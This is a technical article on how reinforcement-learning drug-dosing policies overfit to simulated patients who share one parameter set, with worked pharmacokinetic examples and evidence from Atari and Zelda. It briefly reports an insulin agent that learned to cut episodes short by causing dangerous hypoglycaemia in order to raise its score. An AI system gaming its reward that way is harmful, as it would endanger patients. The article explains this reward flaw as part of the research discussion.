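# Overfitting of reinforcement-learning treatment policies to simulated patients with identical parameters

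## Reinforcement learning on simulated patients

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers use it to search for better drug-dosing rules, such as how much insulin a pump should deliver or how much anaesthetic a patient needs from moment to moment. Most of this work uses simulated patients, which are sets of equations that predict how a body responds to a dose. If every simulated patient has the same physiological constants, a program can score very well with doses that happen to suit those constants and still treat other patients badly. This is called overfitting, which means fitting the training material closely in a way that does not carry over to new material.

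### The dosing loop

For example, an insulin pump can treat people with type 1 diabetes, who produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. A sensor measures their glucose every few minutes, and a controller sets how much insulin the pump delivers. In reinforcement learning, the controller is the *agent*, and everything it acts on (body, sensor, pump) is the *environment*. Each glucose reading is an *observation*, and each dose is an *action*. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. After every action, the agent receives a *reward*, a number that scores the result. An *episode* is one simulated course of treatment, which ends at a time limit or earlier if something goes badly wrong.

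Viroonluecha, Egea-Lopez and Santa (2022) built such an agent in *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients*. It observed the latest glucose reading and chose a dose between 0 and 30 units. It earned one point for each step with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, the usual target range, and nothing for most values outside it. It lost 100 points if glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000 mg/dL, levels that mean serious damage or death.

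Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the *return*, the total reward of one episode. Most algorithms give later rewards slightly less weight. Yu, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, write the return from time $t$ onwards as

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k}$$

where $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Insulin acts with a delay, so a dose affects rewards well after the pump has delivered it. For that reason Viroonluecha and colleagues set $\gamma$ close to 1, at 0.999.

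Training optimizes a policy only for return, which can produce perverse behaviour. In an early version of their agent, Viroonluecha and colleagues used only negative rewards, with larger penalties for riskier glucose levels. Short episodes had the smallest total penalty, so the agent learned to end them by injecting enough insulin to cause dangerously low glucose (hypoglycaemia). A high return therefore shows that a policy suits its environment as built, including any quirks in the design.

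Dosing fits this framework because doses depend on one another. *Toward adaptive therapeutic timing* describes treatment as a chain of choices in which each choice changes the situation for the next. Ribba (2023), in *Reinforcement learning as an innovative model-based approach*, discusses an agent for the anaesthetic propofol that decides every five seconds whether to give a dose. The agent earns more reward the closer the patient's monitored depth of anaesthesia is to its target. Two minutes of these yes-or-no decisions allow more than 16 million different sequences, too many to try one by one.

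### From drug to equations

Pharmacokinetics is the study of what the body does to a drug: how it absorbs the drug, spreads it through the tissues and gets rid of it. Pharmacodynamics is the study of what the drug does to the body. A simulator needs equations for both. A toy version for the insulin pump has one of each:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{u - CL \cdot I}{V}$$

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = p\,(G_0 - G) - S \cdot I \cdot G + m$$

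The first equation describes the pharmacokinetics. The insulin concentration in the blood, $I$, rises with the infusion rate $u$ and falls as the body removes insulin. How fast it falls depends on the clearance $CL$, the volume of blood the body clears of insulin per minute, and on $V$, the volume in which the insulin spreads. The second equation describes the pharmacodynamics. Glucose, $G$, moves at rate $p$ towards $G_0$, the level it would reach without any insulin. Insulin lowers glucose, and its effect is stronger when the patient's insulin sensitivity $S$ is higher. Meals add glucose through the term $m$. Bergman's minimal model, a standard in diabetes research, is a somewhat fuller version of the same idea. A simulator solves equations like these in small time steps and passes the resulting glucose reading, usually with some sensor error, to the agent.

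The constants $CL$, $V$, $p$, $G_0$ and $S$ form the *parameter set* of the simulated patient. They are what makes one patient different from another. Under a steady infusion with no meals, glucose in the toy model settles at

$$G = \frac{G_0}{1 + S u / (p \cdot CL)}$$

If $G_0$ is 300 mg/dL and the infusion makes the fraction $Su/(p \cdot CL)$ equal to 1.5, glucose settles at 120, a good result. In a patient who is twice as sensitive to insulin, or who clears it half as fast, the fraction doubles to 3 and the same infusion lowers glucose to 75, just above the hypoglycaemia threshold of 70. In a patient half as sensitive, glucose settles at 171. These values are invented, but the effect is an ordinary clinical problem. *Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies by Integrating Reinforcement Learning* lists high variability between individuals and a narrow margin between helpful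 and harmful doses among the reasons for tailoring a dose to the patient. Clinicians handle this variability by measuring the drug's concentration or effects and adjusting the dose according to if-then rules. A learned policy is meant to adjust the dose by a finer rule.

The agent observes the patient's readings but not the patient's parameters, which it can infer only from how the readings respond to its doses.

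### Why agents train on simulators

*GUIDE (2026)*, a framework for diabetes decision support, gives the usual reasons for testing new strategies in simulation before trying them on real patients: safety, ethics, cost and time. Reinforcement learning makes all four problems worse because it needs so much experience. In their first trials, Viroonluecha and colleagues trained each agent for a million three-minute steps, equivalent to almost six years of uninterrupted treatment. One of the two algorithms they tried, soft actor-critic, also tended to overdose, and its average episode lasted between about half an hour and a little over two hours before glucose left the permitted range. As Yu and colleagues point out, a learning agent needs failures as well as successes, and researchers cannot deliberately put patients through hypoglycaemia.

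Much of the evidence on dosing agents comes from glucose control, partly for a regulatory reason. According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, the US Food and Drug Administration first accepted the UVA/Padova simulator, the most widely used model of type 1 diabetes, as a substitute for animal trials of automatic insulin control in 2008.

### What varies and what stays fixed

*Towards Effective Patient Simulators (2021)*, a survey of the field, divides an interactive simulator into a prediction model and a reward model. The prediction model covers the patient's starting state, how it changes after each treatment, and what the agent observes of it. Any of these can vary at random. Glucose may start high in one episode and low in the next, and the sensor may misread it. Meals may vary in timing and size. The meal generator in *GUIDE*, for example, produces three main meals a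 day at randomised times. Events such as pump faults can also occur.

A *uniform-parameter simulator* is a simulator in which every patient has the same parameter set. Meals, sensor noise and the other conditions described in the previous paragraph may still vary, but clearance, insulin sensitivity and the other constants stay fixed. A thousand episodes with random meals and noisy sensors give a thousand different glucose curves, all from the same simulated body. The agent therefore gets practice with unexpected meals but not with a patient who clears insulin at half the speed. Because the constants never change during training, the agent can learn a policy that depends on their specific values.

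Whether a simulator is uniform in this sense depends on what a single policy trains on. Viroonluecha and colleagues used 30 virtual patients, each with different constants, but trained a separate agent for each patient. Each agent trained on random meals and noisy readings but only one parameter set, so its simulator was uniform. The number of patients in a study is only an upper limit on the number of parameter sets used to train any one policy.

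### How many patients studies use

Even that upper limit is often low. Citing a systematic review, Viroonluecha and colleagues report that ten of the reviewed proposals used a single simulated patient, and only 3 of the 23 that relied on simulated patients used more than 30. The review, *Reinforcement Learning Application in Diabetes Blood Glucose Control* (Tejedor, Woldaregay and Godtliebsen, 2020), covers 29 studies published between 1990 and 2019. Its table lists nine single-patient studies, not ten, one of which combined the simulated patient with real meal records. Including that study, 24 studies used simulated patients, and they break down as follows.

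| Simulated patients in the study | Number of studies | Source of the patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | AIDA, Bergman and Hovorka models, or combinations |
| 3 | 3 | Bergman and Palumbo models |
| 10 or 11 | 3 | UVA/Padova simulator |
| 20 | 1 | UVA/Padova simulator |
| 28 or 30 | 5 | UVA/Padova simulator |
| 100 | 3 | UVA/Padova simulator (2), own simulation (1) |

Half of the studies had three patients or fewer, and none of those used the UVA/Padova simulator, which comes with a ready-made cohort. The number of patients seems to have depended more on the choice of software than on any view about how many a policy needs.

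Viroonluecha and colleagues give two practical reasons for using few simulated patients. The first is training time. Each patient took seven to ten days, with four to eight trained in parallel, so a set of 30 occupies a machine for at least a month. Classical controllers that plan ahead with a model of the patient need almost no computation by comparison, and researchers have tested them on thousands of virtual patients. The second reason is a shortage of validated patients. The free version of the simulator has 30, and anyone who wanted to generate more had to guess several unpublished parameter values.

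No later review repeats the count in the same form. The closest is by Yu and colleagues, who examined 32 articles on deep reinforcement learning (which uses neural networks) for insulin delivery, most of them from 2020 onwards. They observe that most of the studies rely on virtual platforms with "fixed patient parameters and meal scene settings" and warn of a large gap between such platforms and the real world, but they do not tabulate cohort sizes.

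The number of simulated patients still varies widely between papers. Emerson, James and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, used three virtual patients for both training and evaluation, the adult, the adolescent and the child of median weight in their groups. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses three, and its score is the share of time in the target range during the training episodes, so it does not measure how the policy would perform on a fourth patient. Marchetti, Matarrese and Merone (2025) evaluated an insulin controller on ten simulated adults. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* uses 20 patients, ten adults and ten children. *Privacy-Preserving Glycemic Management in Type 1 Diabetes* uses 30 and distributes them at random among several agents, so training does include differences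 between patients. None of the five papers in this small sample uses only one patient, but all use the same simulator, and none goes beyond the 30 patients in its free version.

### Memorisation, overfitting and the generalisation gap

A policy overfits when its performance improves on the training patients without a matching improvement on patients the agent has never treated. One way this happens is *memorisation*, which here means storing actions or constants that suit the training environments instead of a rule that also works in others.

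The *generalisation gap* puts a number on it. Write $J(\pi, \theta)$ for the average return of policy $\pi$ on a patient with parameter set $\theta$. If the agent trained on the single set $\theta_0$, and $D$ is a distribution of unseen patients, then

$$\text{gap} = J(\pi, \theta_0) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim D}\,[\,J(\pi, \theta)\,]$$

The gap can be calculated the same way for other measures. If a policy keeps its training patient in the target range 90% of the time and patients from $D$ 70% of the time, the gap is 20 percentage points. The gap is hard to interpret unless $D$ is stated, because a policy fitted to one adult may have a small gap on other adults and a much larger one on children. A gap also doesn't prove memorisation, because the new patients may be harder for any controller to treat.

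Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) write in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that agents often overfit to the dynamics of their training environment. They introduce the term *safety generalization gap* for the narrower problem of policies that stay within safety limits on their training patients but violate them on unseen patients. The separate term is useful in medicine because a policy with a good average return can still produce a few dangerous episodes.

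Simulators can overfit too. *Towards Effective Patient Simulators* reports "extreme overfitting" in GYMIC, a sepsis simulator derived from intensive-care records. Some treatments occurred only a few times in those records, always with a good outcome, and in the simulator they became guaranteed cures. GYMIC's model of the patient was wrong, but a policy can overfit to a uniform-parameter simulator even when its equations are perfectly accurate for the one patient they describe.

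A close fit to one patient can be appropriate. Tejedor and colleagues count personalisation among the main attractions of reinforcement learning in diabetes, and training a separate agent for each patient is a direct way to pursue it. If the simulator reproduces the one person who will use the pump, the policy should suit that person's parameters. The fit becomes a problem when other people are to receive the same policy, or when researchers present its score as evidence about patients in general. Even for a single user, a close fit has limits because a real person's parameters change. Yu and colleagues note that glucose control in the same individual varies with daily rhythms, emotional state and outside disturbances.

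## How identical parameters let a policy store the answer

Reinforcement-learning researchers write each step of a simulation as a transition law,

$$P(s' \mid s, a, \theta)$$

which gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, for a patient with parameter set $\theta$. For the insulin pump, $s$ includes the glucose level and the insulin still in the body, and $a$ is the dose.

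The best dose depends on both the state and the constants, so the best policy for a range of patients is a function $\pi^*(s, \theta)$. If $\theta$ has the same value $\theta_0$ in every episode, the function becomes $\pi^*(s, \theta_0)$ and only $s$ varies. A neural network can learn this function without receiving $\theta$ as an input or inferring it. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the doses suit $\theta_0$, which builds the patient's constants into the weights.

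### Training for one patient and training for many

In a uniform-parameter simulator, training looks for the policy that maximises $J(\pi, \theta_0)$, the average return on the one patient. If patients vary according to a distribution $D$, the quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim D}\,[\,J(\pi, \theta)\,]$$

A policy can do very well on the first objective and badly on the second. The second is also harder to score well on, because

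$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,[J(\pi, \theta)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,[\max_\pi J(\pi, \theta)]$$

The right-hand side is the average score if every patient had a tailor-made policy. A shared policy can approach that score only by identifying the type of patient during treatment.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes both cases with one framework. In this framework, the *context* is whatever stays constant within an episode but can change between episodes. The survey gives patients as an example, since people react differently to the same treatment. The agent may see some of the context, such as a patient's medical history. Random events within an episode, such as an unexpected meal, do not change the context.

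Kirk and colleagues also point out that the generalisation gap is always zero when the training and test environments are identical. If a policy is trained and tested on the same simulated patient, there will therefore be no gap, whatever the policy has learned.

### A worked example with a steady infusion

Suppose a pump delivers a drug into the blood at a rate of $R$ milligrams per hour. The concentration $C$ follows the same kind of equation as the insulin in the toy model:

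$$\frac{dC}{dt} = \frac{R}{V} - \frac{CL}{V}\,C$$

The concentration stops changing when the body removes the drug as fast as the pump delivers it. Setting the left-hand side to zero gives the steady-state concentration, $R/CL$. The volume $V$ affects how long the concentration takes to reach this value but not the value itself.

If the training patient has a clearance of 5 litres per hour and the target is 10 mg/L, with 8 to 12.5 acceptable, the right infusion rate is 50 mg/h. An agent can store that rate and apply it without using any measurements.

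A feedback policy could instead use this rule:

$$\text{new rate} = \text{old rate} \times \frac{10}{\text{measured concentration}}$$

If the pump starts at 40 mg/h, the training patient settles at 8 mg/L, and the rule raises the rate to 40 × 10/8 = 50 mg/h. The rule works because the old rate divided by the measured concentration estimates the patient's clearance. The rule and the stored answer lead to the same steady state, so a reward that depends only on the steady state gives both policies the same score.

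Both policies now dose new patients with clearance $CL = 5\,e^{\eta}$, where $\eta$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. This log-normal spread keeps every clearance positive and puts about two thirds of patients between 3.7 and 6.7 L/h. At the stored rate, a patient's drug concentration settles at $10\,e^{-\eta}$ mg/L, which is inside the window only if $\eta$ lies between −0.223 and 0.223, as it does for about 54% of patients. Of the rest, half have too much drug in their blood and half too little. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the stored rate keeps only about 34% in the window.

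The feedback rule starts every patient at 50 mg/h, measures the concentration once at steady state, and adjusts the infusion rate. Without measurement error, every patient ends at exactly 10 mg/L. If the assay is off by about 10%, so that each reading is the true value multiplied by $e^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, the patient settles at $10\,e^{-\varepsilon}$ mg/L. This concentration does not depend on clearance, so about 97% of patients are in the window however much their clearances differ.

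On the training patient, though, measurement error makes the feedback rule worse than the constant. The constant gives 10 mg/L every time, while the error in each reading carries through to the rule's result, which misses the window about 3% of the time. If the reward is minus the squared distance from the target, the constant scores 0 on the training patient and the feedback rule scores about −1. On new patients with a standard deviation of 0.3, the constant scores about −10.5 and the feedback rule still scores about −1. Training on one patient therefore favors the constant, because the reward during training doesn't include its results on other patients.

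A softer version of the rule shows how strongly training pushes in this direction. Let the policy raise the correction factor to a power $w$:

$$\text{new rate} = \text{old rate} \times \left(\frac{10}{\text{measured concentration}}\right)^{w}$$

With $w = 0$ the policy ignores the measurement, and with $w = 1$ it trusts the measurement completely. For a patient who starts at 50 mg/h, the logarithm of the final concentration varies around the logarithm of the target with variance $(1-w)^2\sigma_\eta^2 + w^2\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, where $\sigma_\eta$ is the spread between patients and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ the measurement error. The smallest variance comes from

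$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_\eta^2}{\sigma_\eta^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

With a spread $\sigma_\eta$ of 0.3 and a measurement error of 0.1, the best weight on the measurement is 0.9. If all patients are identical, $\sigma_\eta$ is zero, and the best weight is also zero whenever there is any measurement error. It is then optimal to ignore the measurement.

| Policy | Training patient in window | New patients in window, spread 0.3 | New patients in window, spread 0.5 |
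|---|---|---|---|
| Stored rate of 50 mg/h | 100% | 54% | 34% |
| Feedback, no measurement error | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Feedback, 10% error | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Feedback with $w = 0.9$, 10% error | 99% | 98% | 97% |

The stored rate has a generalisation gap of 46 percentage points at the smaller spread. The full feedback rule has no gap, though its training score is the lowest in the table.

The example makes feedback look easier than it is by assuming that the pump waits for the steady state before measuring. If the volume is 50 litres, the training patient's concentration takes about seven hours to rise from zero to half its steady-state value. A reading then would be 5 mg/L, and the rule would wrongly double the rate. To use feedback, an agent has to learn when to trust a reading as well as how to respond to it, but if it trains on a single patient, it can store the rate instead.

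### What the agent cannot see

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, gave a formal name to problems in which the constants vary from task to task. A Markov decision process is an environment in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and in a *hidden-parameter Markov decision process* the next state also depends on parameters $\theta$ that the agent does not observe. The environment draws $\theta$ from a distribution at the start of each task and keeps it fixed throughout. Their example is an agent that swings bats of different lengths and weights. Killian, Konidaris and Doshi-Velez (2016), in *Transfer Learning Across Patient Variations with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, applied the idea to patients who have the same diagnosis but respond differently to the same treatment.

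*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) notes that the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process when the hidden parameter has a single fixed value. A simulator that gives every patient the same parameters is an example of this special case.

Identical parameters remove one reason for the agent to have a memory. In an ordinary Markov decision process, there is always an optimal policy that uses only the current state. When hidden parameters vary between patients, earlier doses and responses contain information that the current state lacks. In the infusion example, a steady reading of 10 mg/L could come from a patient with a clearance of 5 L/h who receives 50 mg/h, or from one with a clearance of 10 L/h who receives 100 mg/h. Both patients are on target and should stay on their current rates, but a policy that sees only the concentration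 must give them the same rate. The feedback rule avoids this problem because it also uses the previous rate.

A policy without memory can still do better than a constant rate. For example, the rule $R = 50 + 20 \times (10 - C)$ adds 20 mg/h for every mg/L that the concentration is below the target. Under this rule, a patient with a clearance of 10 L/h settles at 8.3 mg/L, inside the window, compared with 5 mg/L at the stored rate. The rule never brings that patient to 10 mg/L, because at that concentration it would return to 50 mg/h. Control engineers call the remaining error an offset.

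Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, turned this observation into a general argument about training on a limited set of environments:

1. After training, the agent has incomplete evidence about the environments it will meet later. Many different environments are consistent with what it has seen.
2. At test time it faces one of them and does not know which.
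3. That environment stays the same for the whole episode, so its identity is a hidden part of the state. The problem is *partially observable*, even if the agent can read every variable inside the environment perfectly.
4. The average test return is therefore the return in a partially observable problem, in which each episode begins with a random draw from the environments that remain possible.

They call this the *epistemic* partially observable Markov decision process, because the hidden part comes from the agent's lack of knowledge. The equality in the last step holds if the assumed range of environments is right. The best policy generally needs memory, because what happens early in an episode helps identify the environment.

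A small experiment by Ghosh and colleagues resembles the infusion example. An agent had to name the item of clothing in a picture and could keep guessing until it was right, losing one point for each wrong guess. A standard algorithm learned to give a single answer for each picture. On new pictures that answer was sometimes wrong, and the agent repeated it at every step. The researchers compared this agent with one that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that tried the labels from most to least likely. All three performed equally well on the training pictures, but the standard version did worst on new ones. Its first guess was always right on the training pictures, so it had no chance to learn what to do after a wrong one.

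The theoretical results are stronger than the experiment. A policy that is optimal in one of the possible environments can have a test return arbitrarily far below the best achievable. The policy with the best test return may even take actions that are suboptimal in every environment. In medicine, a cautious test dose could be such an action, since a doctor who already knew the patient's parameters would skip it.

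The argument is much weaker if one policy is best in every environment. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris found this in cart-pole, a standard control problem in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. They varied the pole's mass and length, but the best policy stayed the same because the cart should always move in the direction the pole is falling. The best policy does change in a navigation task from *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Killian, Konidaris and colleagues, 2017). The action "north" moves the agent up in some versions and down in others, so a stored route can lead away from the goal. Their agent used one exploratory episode to estimate a new version's hidden parameters, then did better than four alternatives, including one that used a single average model for all versions. Dosing is closer to the navigation task when the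 right dose depends on clearance or sensitivity.

Ghosh and colleagues assume that training gives the agent at least some evidence about other environments, but a single simulated patient gives almost none. The agent can learn the effect of a clearance of 5 in detail, but its training data don't show whether other patients' clearances range from 4 to 6 or from 1 to 20. The designer has to supply that information by choosing the parameter sets.

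Even a very capable agent may not learn pharmacology that applies to patients with other parameters. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment's transition probabilities, which an observer can recover from the agent's choices. The longer the sequences of goals the agent can handle, the more accurate the model must be. But a dosing agent usually has a single goal, so the result may not apply to it. The proof also assumes that the transition probabilities never change. An agent that met its conditions in a uniform-parameter simulator would have an accurate model of $P(s' \mid s, a, \theta_0)$, but could still be wrong about the next patient, whose parameters may differ from $\theta_0$.

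According to *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), any agent that solves a decision task robustly must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data. The stored rate of 50 mg/h contains no model of how clearance affects concentration, and it fails as soon as clearance changes.

### Stored constants

The rate of 50 mg/h is a *stored constant*: the policy gives this dose whatever it observes. In a published case, an agent also learned a constant dose, but for a somewhat different reason. Basu, Legault and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing*, trained agents on one randomly chosen virtual patient with type 1 diabetes. The reward was highest for glucose between 100 and 150 mg/dL, with a small penalty for insulin. If glucose fell below 70 or rose above 200, the episode ended with a large penalty. The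 simplest agent observed only the current glucose level and chose a dose from 0 to 5 units. It learned to give the smallest nonzero dose, one unit, at every step.

Basu and colleagues plausibly explain the constant low dose as a compromise. Giving no insulin led to penalties for high glucose, while larger doses kept working for hours and eventually pushed glucose too low. The agent had no information about the insulin still active from earlier doses, so it could not tell when another dose would be dangerous. The policy was poor even for the training patient, only slightly better than a simple hand-written rule. In the infusion example, the agent stores a constant because the constant is optimal, whereas here the agent lacked the information to do better. Identical parameters are therefore only one possible cause of a constant dose.

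Basu and colleagues addressed this by giving the agent an estimate of active insulin, calculated by adding up past doses after reducing each at a fixed rate over time. The improved agent held back insulin when enough was still active, and none of its evaluation episodes ended in hypoglycaemia. However, they acknowledge that the rate depends on the person as well as the drug. A policy can therefore respond sensibly to measurements while still relying on a constant specific to one patient.

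### Stored schedules

A *stored schedule* is a sequence of doses that the agent has learned and that depends only on the time since treatment began. In a simulator with one parameter set, one starting state and no randomness, a deterministic policy produces the same course of treatment every time. Replaying its doses without any measurements would give the same return.

For the infusion patient with a volume of 50 litres, a good schedule is an initial injection of 500 mg followed by an infusion of 50 mg/h. The injection immediately brings the concentration to 10 mg/L, and the infusion keeps it there. In a patient with half the volume, the same injection produces 20 mg/L. In a patient with twice the clearance, the concentration starts at 10 mg/L and gradually falls to 5 mg/L.

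An agent can learn a treatment schedule even if its inputs don't include the time. A network with memory can count steps. A policy that uses only the current measurement can also behave like a schedule, because each drug level may always occur at the same hour in the training patient. Such a policy appears to adjust treatment based on measurements, but its response to a level that occurs earlier or later than it did in training is untested.

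Schedules can be appropriate when a doctor or engineer knows the patient's parameters. *Adaptive Chemotherapy Control under Tumor Heterogeneity via Reinforcement Learning* (Kidane, Motayed and Wang, 2026) used an open-loop plan from optimal control theory as a benchmark for feedback policies, then tested those policies on 100 virtual patients with slightly different parameters.

### Exploited simulator errors

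A stored constant or schedule can still work for a real person with the training patient's parameters, but a policy that depends on an error in the simulator may not work for anyone. This problem is most visible in simulators built from medical records instead of physiological equations. The records contain many different patients, but the finished simulator has one fixed set of transition probabilities, which take the place of $\theta_0$. An agent can learn to exploit errors in these probabilities, such as the guaranteed cures in GYMIC.

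Böck, Malle and colleagues (2022) built such a simulator for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning*. They sorted hourly intensive-care records into several hundred patient states and estimated how often each treatment led from one state to another. The agent chose among up to 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. It received 100 points if the patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died.

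To check for overfitting, the researchers built one simulator from 80% of the data and another from the remaining 20%. The transition probabilities sometimes differed so much that a good action in one simulator was a bad action in the other. As a result, a deterministic policy that was close to optimal in the training simulator produced *looping trajectories*, in which the patient kept returning to earlier states and the episode never ended. The researchers avoided the loops with a randomised policy that chose the best action half the time, the second-best a quarter of the time, and so on. They simulated 10,000 courses of treatment for each comparison between this policy and one that imitated the clinicians in the records.

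| Policy and outcome | Recovery in training simulator | Recovery in test simulator | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, 90 days | 99.80% | 88.76% | 11.04 |
| Clinicians' policy, 90 days | 88.47% | 85.41% | 3.06 |
| Agent, 28 days | 99.95% | 87.08% | 12.87 |
| Clinicians' policy, 28 days | 89.63% | 89.57% | 0.06 |

The drop in the clinicians' policy's score is a rough measure of how much harder the test simulator is. At 90 days the clinicians' policy lost about 3 points and the agent lost 11, so most of the agent's loss probably came from its close fit to the training simulator. The agent still finished ahead of the clinicians' policy at 90 days, which supports the claim in the paper's title, but it finished behind at 28 days. Neither result is strong evidence about real patients, since the test simulator was built from only a fifth of the data and has errors of its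 own. Böck and colleagues expect the gap to shrink with more data.

In *Sepsis World Model*, Kiani, Wang and Xu (2019) used neural networks to predict a sepsis patient's next state, the end of the hospital stay and whether the patient survived. When the reward came only at the end of the stay, the learned policy collapsed to a single action, and its episodes were much shorter than real stays. Kiani and colleagues suspected that the simulator had overfitted to a few treatments that happened to have good outcomes in the records.

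Later trials by Kiani and colleagues suggest that the reward was also partly responsible. Penalizing extreme treatments did not make the agent's actions more varied. When they instead rewarded improvements in lactate and in a standard organ failure score at every step, the agent chose a much more realistic mix of treatments. The episodes remained very short, which they attributed to overfitting in the network that predicted the end of the stay, although that network was about 97% accurate. High accuracy on recorded treatment offers limited protection because a learning agent can try combinations of states and treatments that are rare or absent in the records.

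This collapse looks the same as the constant insulin dose that Basu and colleagues found. Telling them apart requires investigating the cause, for example by changing the reward, the agent's observations or the simulator one at a time.

### When one patient is enough to teach feedback

The infusion example assumes that every episode starts in the same state and that nothing unexpected happens. Most dosing simulators don't meet both assumptions, and varied starting states or unexpected events can make feedback worthwhile even with a single parameter set.

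Varied starting states are one reason for an agent to learn feedback. Suppose some episodes begin with drug already in the training patient's blood. An agent that measures the starting concentration $C_0$ can give an initial injection of $50 \times (10 - C_0)$ mg and reach the target immediately, while a fixed injection of 500 mg would overshoot. The dose does respond to the measurement, but the 50 in the formula is the training patient's volume. In a patient with half the volume, the agent would inject twice the correct dose even with an accurate measurement.

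Research on simulated robots supports training from varied starting states. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, found that the usual training set-ups produced policies tied to one path of movement. Training from more diverse starting positions produced policies that could recover from large pushes. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports that policies trained from a narrow range of starting states often failed from a broader range, although the physics had not changed.

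Random disturbances work in a similar way. If meals come at unpredictable times, an insulin policy needs glucose readings to respond to them. Some disturbances can also mimic differences between patients. A pump that delivers only 80% of the ordered rate throughout an episode produces the same steady-state concentration as a working pump in a patient with 25% higher clearance. An agent trained with many such faults could learn to correct for clearance without training on a second patient. A brief fault or a single unexpected meal would not teach it this, because neither changes the dose that holds the patient steady.

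Exploration has a similar but smaller effect. During training, an agent tries doses it would not normally choose, which move the patient away from the usual course. A policy that corrects these deviations then earns more reward than a fixed schedule. However, Ghosh and colleagues proved that methods that encourage random actions without regard to what the agent is uncertain about can still do arbitrarily worse than the best policy in new environments.

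Memory can also help a policy for reasons unrelated to differences between patients. In simulated chemotherapy with hidden states and noisy observations, *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026) found that policies with memory were much more robust than policies without it, and that their results varied far less from one training run to another. A policy's use of past observations is therefore weak evidence that it has learned to estimate a patient's parameters.

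The formal argument concerns which policies score best, but training does not always find the best one. Without measurement error, the stored rate and the feedback rule score equally well on the training patient, so which one an agent learns depends on the algorithm, the network's initial weights and the doses the agent tries first.

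## Evidence from games: agents that memorise levels

Video games are convenient for studying memorisation because a program can generate thousands of levels, and researchers can test an agent on ones it has never played. The simplest case is a game that never varies.

### Memorised button presses in Atari games

The Arcade Learning Environment is a standard test for reinforcement learning that runs dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a console with no source of randomness. In the original version of the test, nearly every game starts in the same state, and the same button presses always have the same result. A list of button presses that scores well once will therefore score equally well every time. Such a list is equivalent to a stored schedule of doses.

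Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, studied the Brute, an algorithm that some of them had designed to exploit the lack of randomness in the games. The Brute keeps a branching record of the action sequences it has tried and the points they earned. Without randomness, one attempt is enough to determine a sequence's score. The Brute replays the best sequence it has found so far and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one. It doesn't need to interpret the screen. Even so, in an earlier comparison it outscored the best learning algorithm of the time in 45 of 55 games.

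To make this kind of memorisation fail, Machado and colleagues added *sticky actions* to the test. If the agent chooses action $a_t$, the game executes

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

where $A_{t-1}$ is the action it executed at the previous step and $\varsigma$ is 0.25. The agent cannot predict the repeats, so a memorised sequence soon falls out of step with the game, while a policy that reacts to the screen can correct its course.

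They trained the Brute on five games with and without sticky actions. Sticky actions reduced its average score from 6,909 to 308 in Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 in Space Invaders. They did the same with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns to predict from the screen how many future points each action is worth. Its score fell only from 3,501 to 3,123 in Asterix and rose from 673 to 687 in Space Invaders. Without sticky actions, the Brute had scored about twice as much as the DQN in both games.

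Random starting positions are a weaker remedy. Machado and colleagues point out that the game is still deterministic after the start, so methods like the Brute still do well. They also reproduce an older experiment with two versions of another learning method. The version that memorised did much worse under mild randomness. The version trained with random disturbances performed better under them but scored lower in the undisturbed game. The infusion example has the same trade-off, since the constant rate beats noisy feedback on the training patient.

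Sticky actions soon became common. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for this kind of research, turned them on by default, although they typically lowered scores somewhat. Sticky actions only expose an agent that depends on an exact sequence of events, and a DQN that passes this test has still played only one version of each game.

### Training on one Zelda level

Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, tested agents on different levels of the same game. In their version of Zelda, the player has to pick up a key and leave through a door without being killed by enemies. The game has five human-designed levels, and the researchers also wrote a generator that builds new levels of adjustable difficulty from a maze, a key, a door and enemies. The table gives average scores after 60 million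 training steps. The last column covers 30 generated levels at the highest difficulty, none of them used in training.

| Training | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 4 | Generated levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum possible | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 6.87 |
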